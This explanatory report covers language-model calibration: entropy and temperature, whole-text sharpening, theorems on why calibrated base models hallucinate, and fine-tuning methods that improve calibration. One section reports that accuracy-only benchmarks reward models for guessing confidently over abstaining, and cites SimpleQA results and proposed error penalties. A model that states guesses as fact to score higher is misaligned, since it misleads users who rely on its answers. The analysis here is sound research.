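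All these methods reduce entropy, but they make the model a worse predictor of human text. Suppose people continue a sentence with one word 70% of the time and another 30%, and the model's probabilities match. Its entropy and log loss are both 0.611 nats. At a temperature of 0.8, the probabilities become 0.74 and 0.26. The entropy falls to 0.570, but the log loss rises to 0.615.

Base models' next-token probabilities are already close to calibrated when the preceding text is written by humans. Calibration gets worse when that text contains the model's own errors. Lowering the temperature sharpens every prediction, including those that were already well calibrated.

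Cao and colleagues measured this trade-off at temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Each reduction lowered the entropy and raised the log loss. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for small and large models, which may be why people use about the same amount of truncation for both.

Instruction tuning had a similar effect in most cases. It lowered the entropy of the Qwen2.5 models and raised their log loss. The largest models changed the most and ended up with too little entropy. The Llama 3 models were an exception, because tuning seemed to increase their calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was set up incorrectly.

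Higher log loss on Wikipedia articles is not a major concern for someone who wants one good reply, but it matters more when people need variety, for example to generate training data or to combine many answers to one question. A lower temperature also distorts confidence estimates based on repeated samples. If the two words in the example were complete answers, the share of the more common one would rise from 70% to 74%, although the model would be no more likely to be right.

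### Sharpening whole texts

Braverman and colleagues proved that applying a temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens can calibrate entropy without raising log loss. The method, a tilt like those in the previous section, raises the probability of every complete text to the power 1 + λ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and chooses the λ with the lowest log loss on human text. The slope of the log loss with respect to λ is proportional to the difference between two averages of −log p̂, one over human texts and the other over the adjusted model's texts. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the averages are equal and the adjusted model is entropy calibrated. Its log loss can't be higher than before, because the possible choices include λ = 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

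An invented example shows how sharpening whole texts differs from lowering the temperature. A model starts a text with A, at a probability of 0.4, or B, at 0.6. Only one continuation can follow A, while ten equally likely ones can follow B. Squaring the probabilities token by token, as a low temperature can do, gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so the probability of B rises to 0.69. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 0.16 for the single text that starts with A and 0.06² = 0.0036 for each of the ten that start with B, so the probability of B falls to 0.18. If B is an odd word after which the text could go anywhere, whole-text sharpening therefore makes it less common, while a low temperature makes it more common. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) likewise reports that sharpening whole texts favors tokens with a few likely continuations, while a low temperature favors tokens with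 many unlikely ones.

The difficulty is the rescaling, which requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues replace it with a correction to each token. They give a candidate token with probability p a weight of

p^(1 + λ) × e^(−λH),

where H is the future entropy, meaning the entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses that token. In the example, with λ = 1, H is 0 after A and log 10 after B. The weights are 0.16 and 0.36/10 = 0.036, which agree with the result for whole texts. In general the formula is only an approximation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the exact factor, which depends on how likely the continuations of each token are.

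In their main theorem, Cao and colleagues assume that some efficient learning algorithm can predict future entropy on new texts with an average error of at most δ. They prove that a procedure can then bring the entropy to within about 2δ per token of the log loss, plus a small term for imperfect optimization, without raising the log loss. Its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the text. The procedure starts at the last token and works backward, because the future entropy at one position depends on the corrections at all later ones. At each position, it chooses λ to minimize log loss and then trains predictors for the preceding position.

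The procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. For texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 51 million predictors, each trained on data from repeated sampling. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical but offer it as evidence that text can be stable without losing variety. They consider predicting future entropy a fairly simple task, but how accurately a network can do it is unknown.

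Looking only a short way ahead takes less computation. Braverman and colleagues weighted each candidate by the entropy of just the next prediction, which lowered the perplexity of long texts from one of their older models by almost 20 points. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, look four tokens ahead. Their method, EPIC, rules out most candidates early and computes the future entropy of only a few. The entropy of its texts was close to the target across the range they tested, whereas nucleus, top-k and min-p sampling were consistently off even after tuning.

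A language model acting as judge preferred EPIC's stories to those from min-p sampling 58% of the time, compared with 54% for top-k. On grade-school mathematics problems, EPIC was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 79.3% for always choosing the most likely token. All the accuracies in that comparison are multiples of 1/82, so the test may have had only 82 questions, in which case EPIC's lead was five questions. Ahmed and Singh prove that their correction does not raise log loss, but their calibration guarantee covers only the entropy a few tokens after human text, so the evidence for longer texts comes from their measurements.

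Other researchers have tried to sample directly from the sharpened distribution over whole texts, hoping to improve reasoning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing methods don't reach that distribution with a realistic amount of computing. One method develops many partial texts in parallel and regularly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the others. In a run with 64 texts, all the final ones descended from six beginnings. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to approximate the distribution much more closely, but this improved accuracy only for some models and tasks. They raised probabilities to the fourth power without fitting the exponent to human text, so their results don't show whether calibrating entropy improves writing.

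### Text that bounded tests can't distinguish

A theorem published a month after the study by Cao and colleagues seems to point the other way. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that minimizing next-token log loss can produce text that a large class of tests can't tell from the training data. (This is Xinyuan Cao, while the entropy study is by Steven Cao.)

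A test in this theorem takes the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model, and outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's tokens and for the real ones, averaged over all positions in the document. A test could check grammar or the steps of a calculation, for example. The theorem covers every test that a recurrent neural network of limited size and running time can carry out. Such a network reads a text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed set of nodes.

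The proof resembles the argument for semantic calibration. Cao and Vempala show that if a test has an advantage a, lowering the probability of continuations that it flags as coming from the model reduces the log loss by at least a²/(4k) per token, and that a slightly larger network can carry out this change. So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by that much, the developer can conclude, without having to search for one, that no such test exists.

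For k = 10 and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that guesses at random has a loss of 10.8 nats, so at most about 43,000 steps up in size can each reduce the loss by more than the threshold. If the developer picks the starting size at random from ten times that many sizes, then at least 90% of the time the next size up will reduce the loss by no more than the threshold, and training two models will be enough.

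The required size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/a⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test, and it doesn't depend on the length of the document. But the running time can grow as (k·2^k)^(k/a²), which for k = 10 and a = 0.1 has about 4,000 digits even before counting the constant in the exponent. Some such growth seems unavoidable. If documents consist of large numbers followed by their prime factors, a small test can check the factors by multiplying them, but no one knows a fast way for a model to find them.

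The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss on the true distribution of documents. Developers train on a finite sample with methods that don't guarantee the best network, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much data their result would need. Cao and colleagues assume much less about the model, since their procedure corrects any trained model, but they need the predictor of future entropy.

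Cao and Vempala write that their result addresses the accumulation of errors, because the model stays indistinguishable however long the document is. But their tests always start from a real document, so they limit how far the model can stray within k tokens of human text, and not what happens after it has been conditioning on its own output for much longer than that.

Both results hold at once for the model that switches to random tokens. After a human-written opening, it has a 1% chance of switching within the next ten tokens, so no test of those ten tokens can have an advantage above 0.01. Yet over 1,000 tokens, its entropy is almost twice what it should be.

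Both lines of work rely on the same inequality. Cao and Vempala show that if a model has a divergence of ε per token, any k-token test has an advantage of at most √(kε/2). This bound grows with the length of the window, just as the bound of Braverman and colleagues grows with the length of the text. Covering a text of 1,000 tokens requires k = 1,000, which makes the size in the theorem between ten thousand and a million times larger than at k = 10, depending on the size of the tests.

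Cao and Vempala can let the network grow until more size hardly helps, but a real model has a fixed size and may be unable to represent human text exactly. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), minimizing next-token log loss can then produce a model whose output gets worse with length, which does not happen when the model can represent the true distribution. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) finds a cause other than exposure bias, which is that log loss has no upper limit, so a rare context can dominate the total over a long text. In one constructed case, one of the available models is almost exactly right, but minimizing log loss selects another whose error does not shrink as texts get longer.

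## Why a calibrated generator makes some false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Errors that build up over a long text can't explain these wrong dates, because each reply was only five characters long.

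A perfectly calibrated model can still make false statements. Suppose a model has never seen the date of some event and gives each of the 365 possible days the same probability. It is calibrated, because its confidence in any date is 1/365 and it is right 1/365 of the time. But when it generates text, it picks one date at random and states it without the probability, and that date is almost always wrong. Kalai and Vempala used this observation to derive a lower limit on how often a calibrated model makes false statements.

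### Calibration over whole statements

The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. Each training document makes at most one statement, every statement is true, and the documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes. If the model still makes false statements, bad data can't be the only cause.

Let p(y) be the probability that a new document from the source makes the statement y, in any wording, and let g(y) be the probability that the model's text makes it. The model is calibrated if, for every z, the average of p(y) over the statements with g(y) = z is z. Equivalently, one could produce g by sorting the statements into groups and replacing each p(y) with its group's average.

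A calibrated model can make false statements because calibration only requires its probabilities to be correct on average across statements it gives the same probability. Suppose 365 in every million documents give the birthday of one obscure person, always correctly. The true statement then has a probability of 0.000365, and the 364 statements with wrong dates have a probability of zero. A model that hasn't learned the date can give each of the 365 possible statements a probability of 0.000001. The average for the group is correct, so the model is calibrated, but 364/365 of this probability goes to false statements.

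Kalai and Vempala measure miscalibration as the largest difference, over all sets of statements, between a set's probability under g and its probability under the averaged p.

### Estimating what the training data left out

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact absent from the training data. No one can observe it directly, but the Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates it from the training data alone. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents.

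The share of training documents whose fact appears only once estimates how often a new document will bring a new fact. If we remove one training document at random, this share is the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data. The removed document was a random draw from the source, as a new document would be, so the same share estimates the chance for a new document. A fact with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass after n documents and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected estimate, and these differ only by a factor of 1 − p.

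Suppose the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times. Of these mentions, 200 are of people who appear once, and 800 are of 100 people who appear eight times each. The estimate counts mentions rather than people, so it is 200/1,000, or 20%. About 20% of future mentions will therefore be of people whose birthdays the data left out. About 20% of the birthdays that a calibrated base model states must also be for such people, and nearly all of those will be wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how much is missing. The model may well have memorized them, and the predicted errors are about birthdays it never saw.

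The proof has three steps:

1. A calibrated model gives unseen statements almost as much total probability as the source does. Averaging within groups can move some probability from unseen facts to seen ones, but very little, because unseen statements are so numerous and none of them stands out as likely.
2. The training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala call this assumption regularity. Falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, so whichever unseen statements the model favors, nearly all the probability it gives them goes to falsehoods.
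3. The Good–Turing estimate is close to the missing mass when the training set is large.

With a probability of at least 99%, this gives

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n.

With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. The term before it is negligible for statements about who ate what for lunch, when and where, because the false combinations are almost endless. But birthdays have only 364 falsehoods per fact, so this term is 0.82 and the bound is useless. The 20% example relies on the later theorem.

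Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound on the rate of false statements cannot be much higher in general. Suppose a model in the example divides 80% of its probability evenly among the facts it has seen and 20% evenly among all unseen statements. It would be nearly calibrated and make false statements at most 20% of the time.

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, but not systematic ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. It also doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, invented references to books and articles. Publications usually appear many times, in catalogues, on personal web pages and in other works, so few should be missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. Collecting more text may not reduce the share of facts that appear only once, since in many power-law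 distributions that share stays about constant as the data grow.

### Generating is harder than judging

The 2025 theorem by Kalai and colleagues replaces counting with a test in which the model has to tell valid statements from false ones. It holds for any base model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible false ones. |V| and |E| are their sizes.
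- err is the probability that the model's output is in E.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate on the "Is it valid?" test. Half the test items come from real text, which contains only valid statements, and half are random draws from E. The model's own probabilities do the judging: a statement passes if its probability is above 1/|E|.
- δ is the difference between two probabilities, that the model's output passes and that real text passes.

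If the model is answering prompts, |V| and |E| count the possible replies to one prompt. A question about a birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. With a misclassification rate of 0.1 and a δ of 0.01, the error rate is at least

2 × 0.1 − 1/364 − 0.01 = 0.187.

A misclassification rate of 0.1 corresponds to the 20% example. Suppose a model has memorized every birthday in its training data, and 20% of questions are about other people. For those questions, it gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all, including the correct one. The rejected correct dates are 20% of the real half of the test, or 10% of the whole.

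The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only misclassified statements are false ones. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so these false statements contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The misclassified items below the threshold are valid statements. If they make up a share b of real text, they make up b/2 of the test. The model's output must fall below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, is false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

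The proof doesn't depend on the network's design or on writing one word at a time. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use it to extend an earlier lower bound on the error rate, based on facts seen only once in training, to models that take prompts and can validly reply "I don't know". If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear only once, the error rate is at least about 0.19 − δ, with 99% probability. With only a million examples, the allowance for sampling error grows to 0.12, so the lower bound drops to about 0.08 − δ.

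### Why log loss keeps δ small

δ checks calibration for a single set, A, made up of the statements that pass the test. Anyone who can compute the model's probabilities can estimate it by counting how many real texts and how many generated ones are in A. One set is a much weaker check than expected calibration error (ECE), which looks at every level of confidence.

Pretraining should make δ small for the same reason that it favors semantic calibration. Scaling the probabilities of all the statements in A up or down together is a tilt. At zero tilt, the slope of the log loss is the probability of A under the model minus its probability in real text. The size of this slope is δ, so unless δ is zero, some small tilt lowers the loss. This again assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the correction.

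A model can have a small δ without having learned any of the answers. If it gives all 365 dates the same probability for everyone, no date's probability exceeds the threshold of 1/364. A is then empty, so both probabilities and δ are zero. The table compares this model with three others in an invented world where 20% of questions are about people missing from the training data and real text hardly ever contains "I don't know". Both "I don't know" and the correct date count as valid here, so |V|/|E| is 2/364.

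| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower limit on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a random date for everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Knows the dates it has seen, guesses the rest | 0.1 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| Knows the dates it has seen, otherwise says "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |

### What the theorems leave open

The last two models never make a false statement, but their δ is high because they say "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. Log loss would penalize them heavily for this. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say that it is inevitable only for base models, and point out that a program could avoid it by using a database of answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know"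 to everything else.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts this statistical account with a stronger claim from 2024, that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. In that claim, hallucination means any mismatch between the model's outputs and the correct ones, which are given by a computable function. By this definition, "I don't know" would presumably count as a hallucination whenever the function gives an answer, which would explain how both claims can be true.

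The third model no longer matches its training text, but its confidence is still accurate, since it is certain of the dates it gives and they are all correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats hallucination as a form of miscalibration, by which it means a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's title, though it sounds like the opposite, because a model can reduce that mismatch by abstaining even as it moves further from its training text.

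The limits are also uninformative for patterns that a model has learned well. Base models rarely misspell words because they can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, which keeps the misclassification rate, and therefore the lower limit, close to zero. Country capitals are arbitrary facts, but they appear so often in training data that hardly any are missing.

Some patterns are learnable in principle but hard for a particular kind of model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. Similarly, a trigram model uses only the previous two words to predict the next one. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should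 follow, and if the two are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. For questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the theorem without δ, so changing the model's calibration can't remove these errors.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects to treating hallucination mainly as a matter of confidence. If a model has a wrong internal picture of the world, abstaining hides its errors without making it any better at the task. In the table, for example, the third model has learned no more birthdays than the second. The theorems don't conflict with this objection, because they cover only how many statements are false, not how many are useful.

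### New statements, true and false

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough on its own to avoid false statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, every false statement is new, because the training data are all true. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse nearly holds.

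Suppose there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, all equally likely to be true. Any one unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most K/|U|. It follows that, with 99% probability,

rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 100 × K/|U|).

If K/|U| is one in a million, at least 99.99% of the probability a model assigns to new statements goes to false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. A model can avoid this completely only by saying nothing new. It can safely answer "I don't know" as long as that response appears in the training data.

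Without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, Kalai and Vempala's lower limit on the hallucination rate gets weaker as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava also prove a limit that needs no such assumption and doesn't depend on corpus size. But it divides the missing mass by K + 1, so with a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed minimum rate is at most 0.2 in a million, even before subtracting miscalibration. This limit matters in principle but is far too low to predict how often a real model errs.

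They also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. Human and AI judges then decided whether each generated text could be a review. Models that produced more new text failed this test more often. This is weak evidence about factual errors, because the judges checked whether the text looked like a review rather than whether it was true.

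All these results rely on the assumption that the training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that this rules out discovery almost by definition, since any new statement is then almost certain to be false. Chemists, by contrast, can often tell a plausible new compound from an absurd one. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. For the model's output on the frontier, they prove that

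α/(1 − α) ≤ expected true statements / expected false statements ≤ β/(1 − β).

If conjectures on the frontier have a 10% to 30% chance of being true, a calibrated model will produce 0.11 to 0.43 discoveries there for each falsehood. Under calibration, facts that appear only once in the training data raise the limits on true new statements as well as false ones.

They tested this by varying the share of one-offs from 0% to 100% in the earlier materials task and in a second task, which was to find a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. In both tasks, two open models found more of the correct answers when they trained on more one-offs. Wrong answers also became more common for new materials from the same source as the training data. As the theory predicts, the increase in correct answers disappeared in the runs with repeated passes, where calibration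 had worsened.

The evidence matches the theory less closely than it seems to, because the one-offs were combinations of elements or unusual DNA sequences, while the theorems are about counts of single facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues did rule out the alternative explanation that one-offs simply make the data more varied. Discoveries still increased when they kept the number of different combinations constant.

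### How grading rewards guessing

Unlike a base model, a chatbot doesn't have to match its training text. Developers can train it to say "I don't know", and many later training methods do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore has a higher expected score if it gives its best guess, however unsure it is. For example, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero.

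OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the results of two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

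Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. A score like this reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. Rewards that make a model state its doubt as a number ask for more.

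Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it classifies the two answers as inconsistent. The first two columns below show accuracy under ordinary grading, and the last two show the average score with a one-point penalty stated in the question.

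| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalized score | Penalized score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for every model based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for every model based on the penalized score. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, because the safeguard still helped all four models when they weren't told about the penalty. Telling them about it also made them abstain more sensibly even without the safeguard, which raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

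The experiment shows that the choice of score can change which system looks best. It doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers optimizing for accuracy. OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The theorems also give a reason to expect hallucinations in base models before any benchmark is involved.

A model that can search the web has to guess less often. According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5 Thinking with web access answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the ceiling for a test in which about 3% of the questions are faulty. But Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, have no available answer, and that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

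Knowing when to abstain can also be difficult. OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a weak model, since one that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge each answer. Models showed a similar pattern across topics on HalluHard, a newer test described by The Decoder. They tended to give wrong answers about niche subjects, where they had seen a few fragments, and were more likely to abstain on completely unknown ones.

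Kalai and colleagues accept the more practical objection that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to abstain when a test states the penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. Tests with unstated penalties suited to each situation would be more realistic, since a wrong load limit for an elevator matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym, but someone would have to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no category for an answer such as "probably in the autumn", which would have been a good reply to the question about Kalai's birthday.

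## Training choices that improved calibration in fine-tuned models: two studies from 2022

Fine-tuning often makes a model overconfident. Two studies from 2022 compared ways to prevent or correct this. Both mostly used models that choose among a few fixed labels, so later tests are needed to determine whether the results hold for models that write text.

### Five pretrained models on three tasks

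*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) compared 120 combinations of model, size, loss and correction method. The models had to decide whether a review was positive or negative, how one sentence relates logically to another, and which of four continuations of a sentence makes the most sense. Each task also had test data from a second source, so models trained on film reviews, for example, also had to classify restaurant reviews.

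The five pretrained models were BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a base version with 109 to 140 million parameters and a large version with 335 to 350 million. Each model turns a text into a vector, and a small added network uses that vector to compute a probability for each label.

All five models were worse calibrated on the second source than on the first, and their ranking stayed roughly the same. ELECTRA, which is pretrained to spot words that another network has swapped in, had the lowest or nearly the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) everywhere and made the fewest mistakes. BERT had the highest ECE on familiar data. It was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text, compared with 85 to 161 for the others.

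Model size had a mixed effect on calibration. On familiar data, the large versions were slightly worse calibrated than the base versions in two tasks but much better calibrated in the third, which was choosing a continuation. The large versions were better calibrated on the second source and more accurate on both sources, so Xiao and colleagues recommend using them when the budget allows.

### Losses that limit confidence

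Under log loss, a model can always gain by becoming more confident about a training example it already gets right. Label smoothing removes this incentive by changing the target. With K labels and a smoothing rate β, the target t is 1 − β + β/K for the correct label and β/K for each of the others, and the loss is

−(t₁ log p₁ + … + t_K log p_K).

With four labels and β = 0.1, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets. Raising the confidence from 0.925 to 0.99 increases the loss from 0.35 to 0.44.

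Focal loss keeps the original target but gives less weight to easy examples. If p is the probability of the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p.

With γ = 3, an example at p = 0.5 has about 800 times the loss of one at p = 0.9, compared with 7 times under ordinary log loss. Training therefore concentrates on the examples the model still gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

Neither label smoothing nor focal loss is a proper scoring rule. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the label-smoothed loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.68, and focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 0.56. This bias toward lower confidence can be useful because it counteracts the calibration generalization gap that memorization produces, but it can also leave a model underconfident.

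Xiao and colleagues compared five losses on the base version of BERT. Label smoothing, focal loss and log loss with an added penalty for calibration error all gave a lower ECE than plain log loss or the Brier score. The last two are strictly proper scores, but fine-tuning minimizes them only on the training set, so they can still give worse calibration on new data. The smoothing rate was 0.1, and focal loss used a γ of 5 when the model gave the correct class a probability below 0.2, and 3 otherwise.

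With label smoothing, ECE was lower on the second source than on the first. This may be because a model with a confidence of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.93 on familiar data becomes well calibrated if its accuracy drops to 0.87 elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues recommend focal loss because it had low ECE on both sources and was the best at lowering confidence on unfamiliar data.

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues later varied six factors separately, including the number of training steps, the amount of data and the size of the model. They concluded that pretrained models do not learn to become calibrated during fine-tuning. However, methods that learn to estimate confidence from data reduced confidence in wrong predictions.

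### Averaging several predictions

The other approach is to average many predictions. If five networks give a label probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.41, the average is 0.79, which reflects their disagreement. If all five give 0.98, the average is 0.98 even if the label is wrong.

Xiao and colleagues tested three ways to get varied predictions:

- An ensemble consists of separately trained networks. They fine-tuned five with different random seeds.
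- Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, to discourage memorization. Normally all the units are on when the network is in use, but here dropout continues, and the result is the average of ten runs.
- Last-layer variational inference replaces each weight in the final layer with a bell curve. Training adjusts the centers and widths of the curves to minimize the average log loss over sampled weights plus the KL divergence of the curves from a chosen starting distribution, called the prior. Without the second term, the curves could shrink to single points. The result is the average over 50 sampled sets of weights.

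They compared these with temperature scaling, fitted on held-out data from the first source. The paper charts the changes in ECE without listing the values, but the order is clear. Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by dropout and then ensembles, while last-layer variational inference increased it. The reductions were larger on the second source. Temperature scaling also required the least compute, since it adds one parameter to a trained model, whereas an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network.

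### The parts of Plex

In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted a single model that would be reliable in many respects without adjustment for each. They assembled 10 types of task and 40 datasets. Some tasks measure calibration, while others measure whether a model recognizes unfamiliar kinds of input, handles changed data or learns from a few examples. They then extended two large pretrained models, a Vision Transformer for images and Google's T5 for text.

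The first extension, BatchEnsemble, imitates an ensemble at a fraction of the cost. All members share a weight matrix W₀, and member i adds only two vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ. Its own weights are

Wᵢ = W₀ ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ),

which means that the weight in row a and column b of W₀ is multiplied by entry a of rᵢ and entry b of sᵢ. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 contains about a million weights, and each member adds 2,048 numbers, or 0.2%. Plex normally uses this only in the last two blocks of the network.

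The second extension, a Gaussian process layer, lowers confidence on inputs unlike the training data. It takes the network's final vector h(x) and computes features φ(x) = cos(Wh(x) + b), where W and b are random and never change. A weighted sum of the features gives the logit, and the layer also computes a variance for it:

φ(x)ᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x),

where Φ holds the features of the training examples. Suppose there is only one feature, with a value of 1 for the new input. If it was also 1 for 99 training examples and 0 for the rest, the variance is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. If it was 0 for all of them, the variance is 1. For a yes-or-no question with an average logit of 2, the probability of yes is then 0.88 in the first case and about 0.84 in the second, because averaging over uncertain logits pulls the probability towards one half.

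The third extension, a "heteroscedastic" layer, is for inputs that people label differently, such as a photograph that some call a wolf and others a husky. It puts a multivariate bell curve over the logits, whose spread depends on the input. The image version of Plex combines this layer with BatchEnsemble, while the text version, T5-Plex, combines BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian process layer.

### Size and added layers in T5-Plex

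T5 can write text, but the three tests required it to write very little. Two were yes-or-no decisions about whether one sentence follows from another and whether a comment is toxic. In the third, the model classified a request to a chatbot with three tokens, such as "FoodDelivery, Uber, Order".

Tran and colleagues report that the added layers improved ECE by roughly 3% on average, on both familiar and changed data. They found that the layers mattered more than size, since the 250-million-parameter Plex was better calibrated on average than the plain 880-million-parameter T5. They also report a "calibration AUROC", which measures what this report calls discrimination. It rose with model size on sentence inference, from 76.4% to 82.7% and then 86.0%, but stayed between 90.4% and 91.3% on toxic comments.

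Model size mattered more in selective prediction, where the model passes its least certain cases to an expert who is always right. The score measures how well the model and expert together can tell whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. Guessing would score 0.5. The harder test, HANS, contains pairs that mislead models that rely on the words the two sentences share.

| Parameters | Plain T5, ordinary test | T5-Plex, ordinary test | Plain T5, HANS | T5-Plex, HANS |
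|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 0.953 | 0.942 | 0.747 | 0.677 |
| 250 million | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.811 | 0.871 |
| 880 million | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.875 | 0.876 |

The smallest plain T5 scored 0.924 on the ordinary test and the largest scored 0.963. On HANS, the largest scored 0.128 higher than the smallest. The added layers hurt the smallest model, helped the middle one and made almost no difference to the largest. But this score also rises when a model makes better predictions, so the table doesn't refute the claim that the layers matter more for calibration.

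On toxic comments, where only about 10% of the examples are toxic, Monte Carlo dropout did slightly better than Plex at all three sizes.

In the image experiments, low pretraining loss went with good results on most types of task, but not with good calibration. Average calibration error still fell as the image version of Plex got larger. The layers also roughly halved its ECE on familiar images.

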